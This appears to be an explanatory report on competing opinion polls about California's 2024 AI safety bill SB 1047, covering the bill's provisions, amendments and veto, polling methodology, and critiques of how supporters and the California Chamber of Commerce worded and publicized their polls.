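# Rival Opinion Polls on California's AI Safety Bill SB 1047

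## The bill, the two camps and how a poll on an unfamiliar law works

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced it in February. Both houses of the Legislature passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. During the debate over the bill, supporters publicized polls that found majorities of Californians in favor, while the California Chamber of Commerce promoted a poll that found more people opposed than in favor. Most respondents had probably never heard of the bill until a pollster described it, so the bill's contents and the way each side described them matter a good deal for interpreting the results.

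### What the bill required

The duties applied to developers of "covered models". The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered a model if its training took more than 10^26 computing operations and the computing cost more than $100 million. Someone who trained an existing covered model further (fine-tuning) came under the bill only if they spent more than $10 million doing so. In June 2024 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) said that no models of this size were yet known to exist.

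The bill aimed to prevent disasters it called "critical harms." These included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The term also covered damage on that scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a crime if a person did it, and other harms of similar gravity. Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft, build in the ability to shut it down, and write and follow a safety plan that included a testing procedure. Before releasing the model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause a critical harm and keep records that would let outsiders repeat the tests. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release it. From 2026, an outside auditor would check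 compliance every year.

The state Attorney General would enforce these requirements in court. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30% for later violations. For a model just over the threshold, the maximum would be about $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The bill also barred developers from silencing or punishing employees who reported dangers or violations to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner. This protection extended to contractors and some unpaid advisers.

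### From introduction to veto

Wiener introduced the bill on February 7, 2024, according to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, an entry in a database of AI laws. The Senate passed a first version in May by 32 votes to 1. The changes most relevant to this report came on August 15, and people have often described them imprecisely.

The August amendments abolished the Frontier Model Division, a proposed state office that would have reviewed developers' safety certifications, accredited auditors and advised the Attorney General on violations. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at one of the groups sponsoring the bill, explained in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that three of the Division's jobs (updating the computing threshold, issuing safety guidance and writing rules for auditors) went to the existing Government Operations Agency. A separate Board of Frontier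 Models, which would have supervised the Division, survived and grew from five members to nine, so the bill still created a new state body, though one smaller than the Division.

The other change was to civil penalties. The June version let the Attorney General seek one from a developer for a violation that had hurt nobody. After August, penalties for breaking the safety rules required actual harm or an imminent threat. The final text still let the Attorney General ask a court for an injunction over any violation, so Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) and KQED's *California Blinks* were not quite right to describe the change as the end of lawsuits before harm. The power to seek an injunction may matter little in practice, since, as Calvin noted, California courts grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury.

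Wiener also dropped the penalty of perjury for false safety statements and replaced the duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with one of "reasonable care", a familiar standard from accident law. A pollster who wrote a question in July therefore described a somewhat stricter bill than the one that reached the governor.

The Assembly passed the amended bill on August 28 by 48 to 16, according to the official record, the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024). The Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* gave the vote as 49 to 15, and an early news report gave it as 41 to 9. The Senate agreed to the changes on August 29 by 29 to 9, according to his office's *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*.

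Newsom (2024) explained his veto in a letter to the Senate on September 29. He objected mainly to how the bill chose which models to regulate. He argued that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller specialized models might turn out to be equally dangerous. He added that the bill held large models to strict standards even for the most basic tasks, and took no account of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data. He also wanted rules based more firmly on evidence about where AI capabilities were heading. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and allowed that a California-only approach might be warranted. He did not mention polls or public opinion. In September 2025, he signed SB 53, a narrower law by Wiener that requires large AI developers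 to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

### The two camps

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and the youth organization Encode Justice formally sponsored the bill alongside Wiener. The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio backed it, as did the state council of the service employees' union SEIU. Two less expected names joined them in late August. Elon Musk came out in favor, and the AI company Anthropic, which had asked for several of the August amendments, wrote that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh the costs", as Shirin Ghaffary (2024) reported in *Landmark bill aimed at stopping AI from causing ‘severe harm’*.

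The most active pollster on this side of the argument was the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank led by Daniel Colson that favors regulation and regularly polls Americans about AI. AIPI was not neutral, although it was not one of the bill's sponsors and does not appear on the Assembly committee's June list of registered supporters.

The opponents included Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024), as well as the startup incubator Y Combinator and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Prominent Democrats also opposed the bill. Nancy Pelosi criticized it, and eight California members of the House of Representatives wrote to Newsom in mid-August urging a veto, according to the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024).

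Two of the lobby groups that opposed the bill have confusingly similar names. The California Chamber of Commerce, or CalChamber, describes itself as the state's largest "broad-based business advocate to government" (CalChamber, 2024). It led a coalition of trade associations against the bill and promoted the opponents' poll, which the firm Bold Decision carried out. Chamber of Progress is a technology industry association with an address in Virginia. The Assembly committee listed the two as separate opponents.

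Their arguments overlapped but differed in emphasis. In a March 11 letter, Chamber of Progress (2024) complained that the bill would make developers guard against "every conceivable harm" and would entrench the largest existing models at the expense of newcomers. CalChamber focused more on liability and the state's economy. In August, its coalition told Assembly members in the California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024) that the bill would hold developers liable for harm from models that other people built on theirs and would weaken California's position while other countries pulled ahead.

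### Asking people about a law they do not know

SB 1047 was one of roughly 50 AI-related bills before the Legislature that year, by the Los Angeles Times' count. Few voters follow state legislation that closely, and even those who did would have had trouble predicting the bill's effects. Thad Kousser, a political scientist at UC San Diego, told KQED that he could not fully predict how it would have affected the AI industry, and that many people in Sacramento could not either. A survey respondent has to judge the bill from a sentence or a paragraph, in perhaps half a minute.

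Many people will give an opinion on a law they know nothing about. In the late 1970s George Bishop and colleagues at the University of Cincinnati asked local residents about a "Public Affairs Act" that did not exist, and about a third of them offered an opinion on it. Answers about a real but obscure bill can still show, for example, whether people like the idea of compulsory safety tests or distrust large technology companies. But people are reacting to the poll's description of the bill, so their answers reflect opinion on the bill itself only as far as that description is fair.

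The two camps could not agree on a fair description of SB 1047. Wiener's office said the bill required developers of the most advanced systems to test them for the ability to cause critical harm. CalChamber's coalition said developers would be liable for other people's products "even if they had no role" in building them. Wiener's summary would probably win more support. CalChamber's is less faithful on this point to the final text, which excluded harms that the developer's own model did not cause or "materially enable". But a developer who released a model openly could still have faced a lawsuit after a stranger misused it, and Wiener's summary leaves that out because it mentions only safety tests.

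A question is leading if its description or arguments favor one answer, even if everything in it is true. A pollster can lead respondents by mentioning a law's benefits but not its drawbacks, or vice versa.

Support for a bill in a poll also depends on whether respondents can answer "not sure," so the figure means little to a reader who doesn't know if that option was offered. Suppose 35% of people favor a bill, 25% oppose it and 40% have no view. A poll that offers "not sure" will show roughly those figures. Without that option, most of the 40% will pick a side, relying almost entirely on the poll's description of the bill. If all of them do and they split two to one in favor, support rises from 35% to about 62%, though nobody has changed their mind. Net support, the percentage in favor minus the percentage opposed, rises less, from 10 points to about 23.

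Polls also differ in whom they survey. Some cover all adults or all registered voters. Others cover only likely voters, those the pollster expects to vote in the next election based on their past voting or stated plans. Many polls now use an online panel, a pool of people who have signed up to take surveys, usually for a small reward. Panel members are not a random sample of the public, so pollsters weight the answers, counting some respondents more heavily than others until the sample matches the population on traits such as age, sex and education. Weighting cannot correct for differences the pollster has not measured. For example, people who enjoy taking online surveys might feel differently about technology from people who never take them.

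Pollsters usually report a margin of error, the range that chance in sampling alone would produce, at 95% confidence. For a simple random sample of n people in which a share p gives some answer, it is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). With an even split, the margin is 3.1 percentage points either way for 1,000 respondents and 4.4 for 500. The margin on net support is wider, because a person who switches sides changes both the share in favor and the share opposed. For a poll of 1,000 with 50% in favor and 30% opposed, it is about 5.4 points. Two polls of 1,000 people who answer the same question should seldom differ by more than four or five points on the share in favor. Differences of tens of points between polls on one bill are too large to be due to chance. The margin of error does not cover the effects of wording, so a badly slanted question put to 10,000 people would still give a wrong result,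 even though the margin would be small.

Campaigns sometimes slant poll questions on purpose for a legitimate reason, which is to test messages. In message testing, a pollster reads people the arguments a campaign is considering and sees which ones persuade them. Often the pollster asks for an opinion first, presents the arguments, and then asks again. The second answer helps a strategist judge how people might react to an advertisement, but it is a poor guide to what the public thinks now, because most people have not heard the arguments.

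Critics often call message tests "push polls", a term with a strict meaning and a loose one. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR, 2022) sets out the strict meaning, under which a push poll is telemarketing disguised as research and aims to persuade large numbers of voters. The typical signs are a very short list of questions about a single candidate or issue, uniformly negative or uniformly positive descriptions, a caller who gives a false name or none, and calls to many thousands of people. AAPOR (2017) also says that such calls try to change opinions rather than measure them. The Democratic pollster Mark Mellman, quoted in Roll Call (2017), insisted that the profession had long agreed on this meaning and that private definitions only make it harder to communicate.

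People also use "push poll" loosely for any poll whose wording pushes respondents toward one answer, but this is usually a mistake by AAPOR's definition. A pollster who questions 1,000 Californians, asks their age and education and publishes the percentages is not running a telemarketing campaign, however slanted the questions. Persuading 1,000 people would have almost no effect in a state with more than 20 million registered voters. Slanted questions can still make the results misleading, and AAPOR holds message tests to the same ethical standards as any other poll, which include avoiding false or misleading statements and treating respondents fairly.

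## The supporters' polls and how they were used

Supporters of SB 1047 had good grounds for calling it popular. From May to September 2024, pollsters who worked for them or sympathized with them repeatedly found majorities for the bill, with support never below 59%. They polled by phone and online, in English and Spanish, and surveyed likely voters, registered voters and Latino voters. Wherever they broke down results by party, more Republicans favored the bill than opposed it. One unlucky sample or careless pollster cannot account for all of these results, but favorable descriptions of the bill could account for some of the support. Supporters also often claimed more than their polls had measured.

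### Who ran the polls and what they found

The earliest figure comes from David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024). The firm's summary did not name its client, but Gardiner and Korte (2024), in the Politico California newsletter *'Little Tech' brings a big flex to Sacramento*, identified the client as the Center for AI Safety, whose lobbying arm co-sponsored the bill.

AIPI ran three polls over the summer. It describes its core mission as demonstrating that the public has valid concerns about AI, and it hopes to "gauge and shape public opinion", so it had a stake in the results. AIPI's *Poll Finds Majority of Californians Back Safeguards on AI Usage* (2023) drew on a survey that it ran with Encode Justice, which later co-sponsored the bill. AIPI announced its first SB 1047 poll in *California Voters, Including Tech Workers, Strongly Support AI Regulation Bill SB1047*.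 The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI and other technologies, provides the full questions and answers in *SB 1047 Survey* (2024). AIPI reported the second poll in *Poll: Californians Support Strong Version of SB1047*.

In September YouGov, an online polling firm, surveyed voters across the country for Economic Security Project Action, a national group allied with one of the bill's co-sponsors. The group published the results in its *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024). The same month the Latino Community Foundation (2024) announced a poll of Latino voters in California, which BSP Research conducted and two other California foundations paid for. The announcement gave no figure for SB 1047. The 75% figure comes from Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024), which cited Question 34 of the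 foundation's poll.

| Pollster | Dates in 2024 | Sample | Margin of error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Binder Research | May 18–22 | 800 likely California voters | ±3.5 | 77% support |
| AIPI | July 9 | 1,000 Californians | ±5.2 | 59% support, 20% oppose |
| AIPI | August 4–5 | 1,000 California voters | ±4.9 | 65% support, 25% oppose |
| AIPI, third poll | Later in August | California voters | ±4.2 | 70% support |
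| YouGov for Economic Security Project Action | September 11–13 | 1,136 registered voters nationwide | ±3.1 | 78% support, 12% oppose |
| BSP Research for Latino Community Foundation | Announced in September | 902 Latino voters in California | ±3.3 | 75% support |

AIPI's margins are wide for samples of 1,000 because weighting makes a sample less precise. A simple random sample of about 355 people would give a margin of 5.2 points.

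The 70% in AIPI's third poll is easy to confuse with the 70% of people in its early-August poll who agreed more with the supporters' arguments than with the opponents'. When AIPI publicized the third poll, it warned that if Newsom vetoed the bill, voters would blame him for an AI-enabled catastrophe.

Support crossed party lines, but Republican support varied by poll. Binder found 73% of Republicans in favor, while AIPI found 44% in favor and 33% opposed in July, then 57% in favor in early August. Governing's *What Do California Latinos Think About AI?* reported that 56% of Latino voters called AI "just a new tool", while 44% thought it a bad idea that would cost jobs, so their support for regulation did not seem to come from hostility to AI.

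A poll with no evident tie to either camp also helped supporters. Hetrick (2024), in *Poll: Katie Porter the early frontrunner for California governor*, described a survey of 1,685 likely voters by researchers at the University of Southern California and two California State University campuses. Between September 12 and 25, they found 56.9% in favor of SB 1047 and 14.7% opposed. The share in favor is lower than in any of the supporters' polls, but the 42-point lead is slightly larger than AIPI's leads of 39 in July and 40 in early August. AIPI's leads don't look inflated by this comparison, though Hetrick did not print the exact question, and a one-sided description could have produced a similar lead.

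### What respondents heard

Binder's respondents heard about a proposal that would make companies developing the most powerful AI systems "test for safety risks before releasing them". If the tests showed that a system could cause catastrophic harm, such as shutting down the power grid or creating biological weapons, the company would have to add "reasonable safeguards". A company that failed to do this could be "held accountable" by the state Attorney General.

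This description of the bill is roughly accurate, but it includes no argument against the bill and does not mention audits, compliance costs or the size of the penalties. Few people would object to reasonable safeguards against biological weapons, so it is not surprising that 77% of respondents said they supported the proposal.

Binder then gave respondents more information about the bill's core provisions, and support rose to 82%. Support usually rises in a message test like this, so the second figure is a poor guide to existing opinion. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #40* nevertheless reported that 82% of the state's voters "support the core provisions of SB 1047", without mentioning the lower first figure.

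YouGov reused Binder's description almost word for word, adding an opening sentence saying that California's legislature had passed the bill and that it could have national effects because so many AI companies are based there. Economic Security Project Action presented the national result as similar to Binder's 77%. The results were similar, but partly because the two polls used nearly the same text. YouGov's poll showed that Binder's description was also popular outside California, but not that the description was fair.

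AIPI was more even-handed. In July it told respondents that the bill would require safety tests and make developers liable for catastrophic harm if "they did not take appropriate precautions". It then gave the supporters' case, which was about cyberattacks and biological weapons. Finally, it gave the opponents' case, which was that the bill would harm innovation, create needless red tape, push companies out of California and hit small and open-source developers hardest. Opponents had actually made these arguments, and AIPI gave them about as much space as the supporters' arguments.

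AIPI also had the opponents accuse supporters of "fear mongering", which someone who has just read about biological weapons may take as a refusal to discuss the danger. The question left out the argument CalChamber's coalition stressed most, that a developer might be held liable for harm from a model somebody else had modified. A critic of the bill would probably have replaced the accusation with the liability argument. It is hard to tell from the July poll alone how much difference this would have made.

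After the veto, the journalist Garrison Lovely wrote in The Guardian (*Californians Want Controls on AI*, 2024) that six statewide polls had presented arguments for and against the bill and found strong majorities in support. Lovely did not list the six, and the number looks too high. AIPI's July and early-August polls fit the description, and its third poll probably does. The fourth is the joint poll in *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*, whose questions AIPI wrote with a critic of the bill. Binder's published question has no opposing argument, and the Latino Community Foundation surveyed only Latino voters. The university poll doesn't fit either, because Lovely acknowledged that groups sympathetic to the bill had commissioned or conducted all six.

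### The claim that support rose

Lovely added that support had risen over time. AIPI's three polls found support of 59%, 65% and 70%, which seems to confirm this, but the first increase, from July to early August, could be due to sampling error. Because both polls have sampling error, the margin on the difference between them is wider than the margin on either one. It is √(5.2² + 4.9²), or about 7.1 points, and the gain was 6. Opposition also rose, from 20% to 25%, so net support was almost unchanged at 40 points.

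The share of people who took neither side changed more, falling from about 22% to 10%. This drop is unlikely to be due to chance, because its margin of error is only about 5 points. AIPI might have changed the answer options. It did not list them in its August release, but 14% to 28% of respondents took neither side on its questions about possible amendments, so it had not removed "not sure" from the whole survey. It might also have reached a more opinionated group of people, or a month of news coverage might have helped some of them decide.

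People gave firmer answers throughout the August poll than in the earlier one. Support for requiring safety measures rose from 74% to 83%, and support for holding developers liable for catastrophic harm rose from 70% to 80%.

Two results do support Lovely's claim. The share who agreed more with the supporters' arguments rose from 57% in July to 70% in early August, while the opponents' share stayed at 16%. Support for the bill also rose 11 points, from 59% in July to 70% later in August, which is more than the margin of error of about 6.7 points. Support in AIPI's polls probably did rise over the summer, though part of the gain may reflect fewer people answering "not sure".

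Other polls show no such trend. Binder had already found 77% in May, and the joint poll found 62% in September. The questions differed, so those figures don't show a decline either.

### Polls in the lobbying fight

Supporters began using the poll numbers in June. On June 21, Y Combinator published a letter against the bill, signed by more than 140 AI startup founders. In their report on the letter, Gardiner and Korte noted that the bill's proponents believed the public was on their side. They reported Binder's 77% as the level of support for SB 1047, without telling readers how Binder had described the proposal.

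A month later the Future of Life Institute publicized AIPI's first poll in *Poll Shows Broad Popularity of CA SB1047 to Regulate AI* (2024), which described a 59% majority as "broad and overwhelming support". The institute's executive director, Anthony Aguirre, said the data confirmed "how little impact" opponents' efforts to discredit the bill had had. A single poll cannot show that without an earlier figure to compare it with. The obvious one was Binder's 77%, which at face value would mean that support had fallen by 18 points in seven weeks. The difference in wording between the polls is a much more likely explanation, so the comparison provides no evidence about the effect of the opponents' campaign.

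AIPI made some mistakes in its announcement of the July poll. It wrote that support was "even higher" among independents, at 51%, when overall support was 59%. It also reported that 73% wanted companies to test large models for catastrophic risks. In the full results, that figure was 67%, and 73% was the result for a question about emergency shutdown.

Both organizations also stressed that 64% of tech workers supported the bill and only 17% opposed it. The figure was useful because it suggested that the industry's own employees disagreed with its lobbyists. The detailed tables from the Future of Life Institute do not give the number of tech workers in the sample, but a reader can estimate it. For instance, 71% of tech workers, 51% of everyone else and 53% of the whole sample supported creating the Frontier Model Division, so tech workers made up about a tenth of the total, or roughly 100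 people. The margin of error for a random sample of 100 is almost 10 points, and AIPI's heavy weighting probably raises it to around 16. It is fairly safe to conclude that more tech workers favored the bill than opposed it, but the poll cannot show that they were more likely to support it than other Californians, 58% of whom were in favor. The category also covered anyone who worked in tech, and most of them presumably did not build AI models.

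In August AIPI turned its polling on a single company. Anthropic had told legislators that it would support the bill if they amended it, and AIPI reported that voters rejected its ideas:

- 69% wanted the bill to enforce safety standards before any harm occurred, while 17% agreed with holding companies liable only after a catastrophe.
- 56% wanted to keep the Frontier Model Division, and 16% wanted to remove it.
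- 69% wanted broad protection for whistleblowers, including contractors, and 17% preferred narrower rules.
- 51% opposed letting companies redact parts of their published safety protocols, and 25% would have allowed it.

Overall, 55% of respondents thought the bill was good policy as it stood, and 23% wanted it less strict. Daniel Colson, AIPI's director, called this an "undeniable public mandate" for the version without tech companies' changes.

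Quick answers about the internal workings of a bill are weak support for that conclusion. AIPI also simplified Anthropic's position. According to the Center for AI Safety, the company wanted to remove civil penalties for violations unless they led to harm "or an imminent risk to public safety". AIPI left out the second condition in its release, which made the proposal sound more reckless. If respondents saw the same summary, some of them were rejecting a proposal Anthropic had not made.

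Despite the poll, Wiener removed the Frontier Model Division from the bill on August 15 and limited the penalties much as Anthropic had asked. Voters do not seem to have minded. The university poll in September found a 42-point lead for the amended bill, about the same as AIPI's lead for the original. The comparison is rough because the two questions were different, but support would probably have fallen at least a little if voters had been strongly attached to the deleted parts.

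By September, supporters were using polls to press Newsom to sign the bill. Economic Security Project Action released the YouGov poll on September 18, while the bill was on his desk, and announced that 80% of registered voters nationwide wanted him to sign it. YouGov had offered only two answers to that question, sign or reject. On the previous question, which included a "not sure" option, 78% supported the bill, 12% opposed it and 10% were unsure. Without that option, the supporters' side gained 2 points and the opponents' side gained 8, so most of the undecided voters apparently chose rejection when they had to pick.

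Details like these were soon left out. A campaign page titled *Help spread the word!* asked influencers to record short videos for Newsom and told them that "80% of Americans support" the regulation. *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024), a Fortune report, more accurately gave the figure as nearly 80% of voters nationally. The published YouGov results did not show separate figures for California voters, to whom Newsom answers.

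### The charge after the veto

The bill's co-sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, responded to the veto the same day in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). They described a "broad bipartisan coalition" behind the bill and counted "77% of California voters" as part of it, alongside unions, academics and employees of AI companies. They also listed the Latino Community Foundation, so the foundation's poll came from a supporter too. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action said the veto showed a "dangerous disconnect between public interest and policy action".

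Writers sympathetic to the bill were blunter. The left-wing magazine Jacobin ran the headline *With Newsom’s Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* (2024). Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires* accused the governor of "ignoring his constituents". Astral Codex Ten, a blog that had backed the bill, named "The Average Californian" as the bill's most important supporter in *SB 1047 our side of the story*.

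In July, AIPI had asked Californians what Newsom should do if the bill reached him, and the answers in the Future of Life Institute's tables support part of this charge. People wanted him to sign by 52% to 14%, but 34% were not sure, even though AIPI had already shown them the arguments on both sides twice. When it asked how their state legislators should vote, 47% chose yes, 15% no, and 38% were not sure. At the start of the survey, 59% of the same people had backed the bill, so many supporters were not ready to tell a politician to act on it.

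Fewer still expected it to affect their vote. If their state representative supported the bill, 38% said they would be more likely to vote for that person, 16% said they would be more likely to vote against, and 47% said it would make no difference. These figures probably overstate the effect, because respondents had just answered a dozen questions about AI and would be thinking about it less when they voted. AIPI acknowledged that AI was "less salient as a political issue than other topics".

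Newsom went against the larger side of public opinion, as far as these polls can measure it. They give less support for calling 77% of voters members of a coalition. That figure came from a May survey that described the bill without giving any argument against it, and many respondents had probably forgotten the question by the time he vetoed the bill.

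## The California Chamber of Commerce poll and the dispute over it

Opponents of SB 1047 had a fair complaint about polls like Binder's, which described the disasters the bill might prevent but none of its costs. A voter who likes the idea of safety tests might reconsider after hearing that they could reduce jobs in California, and voters would hear that argument in a real campaign. The poll that CalChamber promoted seemed to support this. The polling firm Bold Decision interviewed 1,005 likely voters online from August 9 to 12, 2024. More of them viewed AI positively than negatively, and 80% thought it very or somewhat important for California to lead the industry. After reading about SB 1047 and its possible costs, 46% opposed it, 28% supported it and 26% were neutral.

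*California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024), a memo by a partner at Bold Decision, gave a margin of error of 3.09 points. That is exactly the margin for a simple random sample of 1,005 people, with no allowance for weighting, so the true margin is probably wider. The opposition's 18-point lead is still much too large to be chance. Yet respondents to an AIPI poll that ended only four days before Bold Decision's began favored the bill by 65% to 25%.

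Rosenblatt did not name a client. CalChamber circulated the results and later defended the wording, so it probably paid for the poll.

### What respondents read before the bill came up

The first published questions are neutral. Bold Decision asked how much people had heard about AI recently, and 87% said "a lot" or "some". It then asked for their general view of AI, and 33% were positive, 26% negative and 37% neutral. Rosenblatt's summary that voters "generally feel positive" is generous, since only a third gave a positive view.

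Respondents then read that California had historically been a global leader in innovation, that many people believed AI would benefit everyday consumers, and that "experts estimate" it could bring the state $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million new jobs within five years. After this introduction, Bold Decision asked how important it was for California to lead the AI industry, and 42% said "very important" and 38% "somewhat important".

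Rosenblatt did not say who the experts were, and their jobs figure is hard to believe. California had about 18.2 million employees in 2023, according to Encina Advisors (2025), a consultancy whose studies of bills are published by CalChamber's foundation. Eleven million more would be a 60% increase in five years. The investment figure is more plausible. AI startups in the San Francisco Bay Area alone raised $27.4 billion in 2023, and $400 billion over five years would average roughly three times that amount a year.

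Few people would object to leading an industry expected to bring 11 million jobs, so the 80% result is weak evidence of what Californians thought before they read the introduction. The question may also have affected answers to the next one. People who had just agreed that California should lead in AI then read about a bill that might drive AI companies away, and opposing it was consistent with their previous answer. Bold Decision could have measured this effect only by asking some respondents about the bill first, and Rosenblatt reported no such test.

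He listed the questions as "key highlights", so the poll may have included others. He published no question about whether people had heard of SB 1047, and no results by party, age or region.

### The bill question, checked against the bill

Before asking for an opinion on SB 1047, Bold Decision told respondents that the bill would create a new state agency, that small startups could face heavy fines, and that companies might leave California. It gave no argument for the bill and did not mention safety tests or catastrophic harm, so respondents could not have learned from the poll what the bill was for.

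The July 3 version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) was current when respondents answered. It would have created a new regulator, the Frontier Model Division, under a board. "Agency" is a fair enough word for the Division, which could have charged developers fees and was to update the computing threshold by 2027.

The question's claim that the agency would "determine how AI models can be developed" was overstated. Developers would have written their own safety plans and made most of the decisions themselves. They would have had to "consider" guidance from the Division and the federal standards institute, but would not have needed the Division's permission to train or release a model. The Division would also have had some indirect influence over development, because it was to draft model jury instructions for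 lawsuits under the bill.

The claim about fines was that the law would require "small startup companies" to "potentially pay tens of millions of dollars" if they did not carry out "orders from state bureaucrats". The amount was about right, since the maximum fines for a newly trained model started at around $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations. In July the bill still allowed penalties for violations that had hurt nobody.

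The poll's phrase "small startup companies" was misleading, because newly trained models were covered only if they cost more than $100 million to train. However, the July text also covered anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, whatever the cost. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, that fine-tuning would cost about $30 million, and less as computing became cheaper. A well-funded startup might conceivably have spent that. The August amendments added a $10 million minimum for fine-tuning, which removed most of the problem.

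Encina Advisors' *Economic Impacts of 2024 Bills* (2024), dated the last day of Bold Decision's fieldwork, argued more fully that startups had reason to worry. Quoting an interview published by Andreessen Horowitz, it asked whether the $100 million threshold included data, researchers' salaries and earlier training runs. It also argued that growing computing power would bring startups' models over the threshold. The July text counted only computing, at the market price of cloud services, so data and salaries were excluded. It also covered a new model only if it exceeded the thresholds for both operations and cost, so cheaper computing alone would not have brought in small companies that trained their own models. Encina was right that the text did not say whether earlier runs counted.

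The poll's reference to "orders from state bureaucrats" had almost no basis in the bill. The Division could issue guidance, but it could not tell a developer how to build a model. Penalties were for breaking the bill's own rules, such as the duty to follow a safety plan or to report a safety incident within 72 hours. The Attorney General would have had to sue, and a court would have decided whether to impose a penalty.

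The claim about companies leaving began with "some say", so it was true because opponents did say it, whether or not their prediction was sound. Encina concluded that "substantial portions" of California's AI industries would close or move out of state. It did not estimate how many companies or jobs that meant, explaining that the industry was too young for the loss to be easy to quantify. Its evidence was mainly that California had a large share of the industry and that the bill created legal uncertainty, which is not enough to show that companies would leave.

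Developers also had a good reason to stay. The American Prospect pointed out that the bill would have applied to any company doing business in California, so moving headquarters to Texas would not have exempted a developer. Researchers at leading AI companies dismissed the idea of an exodus, and one called it "complete nonsense". However, they were anonymous, and researchers do not usually decide where a company invests. The bill might have discouraged some future investment without causing anyone to move. Bold Decision's respondents read the warning but none of the arguments against it.

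The question left out the argument CalChamber was making most forcefully. On August 9, the day fieldwork began, CalChamber complained that developers would be liable for harmful uses they had failed to foresee, "even if a third party jailbreaks the model", that is, tricks it into ignoring its safeguards. It also warned about the effect on open-source AI. Both objections had more basis in the bill's text than the one about small startups and bureaucrats, though they are harder to explain in a sentence.

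Rosenblatt's summary went beyond the poll results. He wrote that likely voters "express great concern" that laws such as SB 1047 might hamper innovation and hurt jobs, but no published question asked whether they had these concerns. Bold Decision told respondents that some people had them, then asked whether respondents supported the bill.

### How the poll came out

The poll became public on August 28, the day of the Assembly vote and 16 days after the last interview. Between those dates, Wiener had dropped the Frontier Model Division and narrowed the fines. The claim about a new state body still had some basis because the Board of Frontier Models remained, but the question described the bill less accurately than when people answered it. Rosenblatt's memo does not mention the changes.

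Gardiner and Korte (2024), in *Newsom's scaled-back surrogate role*, that morning's edition of Politico's California newsletter, wrote that CalChamber was circulating a poll in which a plurality opposed the bill. They added that respondents had answered after hearing that the bill could push "investment and jobs away from California", which was more than they had told readers about Binder's question in June. They also reported AIPI's new figure of 70% support. They did not mention the small startups or the state bureaucrats, and readers could not check the wording because CalChamber had not yet published the full results.

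It did so that afternoon or evening, according to Lovely (2024) in the American Prospect article *Tech Industry Uses Push Poll to Stop California AI Bill*. Lovely had obtained the question separately and printed it in full. The Assembly passed the bill by a wide margin, so if CalChamber hoped to sway the vote, it had little success.

Wiener told Lovely that it was "the most over the top, manipulative push poll question I've ever seen" and that it described "a made-up bill no one is authoring". Teri Olle, whose organization co-sponsored the bill, called the poll "questionable at best and devious at worst". Both had an obvious interest in discrediting the poll. But a Democratic strategist with no connection to the bill, whom Lovely did not name, called the question "really badly biased" and AIPI's "much fairer". Olle and the strategist both said that even the Chamber's wording had not produced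 a majority against the bill.

Denise Davis replied for CalChamber that the question came directly from language in the bill, and highlighted the text on financial penalties. Her reply is a good defense of the dollar amounts but not of the rest of the question. The bill's July text does not mention bureaucrats, and it mentions startups in a passage about keeping AI innovation and computing accessible to them.

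Wiener's phrase "made-up bill" was also an exaggeration, since his bill included the new state office and the large fines when people answered the poll. In his rebuttal, Lovely said the Attorney General could sue if a model caused harm or imminently threatened public safety, but that described the amended bill, not the one respondents had been asked about.

### Whether it was a push poll

The Chamber's poll was not a push poll in the strict sense of telemarketing disguised as a survey. Bold Decision questioned only about a thousand people, asked about AI in general as well as the bill, and published percentages under its own name. The Insights Association, a trade body for market researchers, notes that serious polls can contain "push" questions with "explosive or even incorrect information" without becoming campaign advocacy. The association was on a list of SB 1047's opponents, but its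 definition of a push poll agrees with that of AAPOR, which had no evident stake in the bill.

Wiener and the strategist were more accurate when they complained about a push *question*. The poll failed AAPOR's test against false or misleading statements because it misdescribed who would be fined and for what. AAPOR also says that legitimate message tests usually mention both sides of an issue or ask about more than one candidate, and this poll did neither.

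The poll would still have been useful to CalChamber as a message test, because it showed that a campaign about jobs and startups could put the bill's supporters on the defensive, at least until they replied. The dispute arose because CalChamber published the result as voters' opinion of SB 1047.

### The opponents' other numbers

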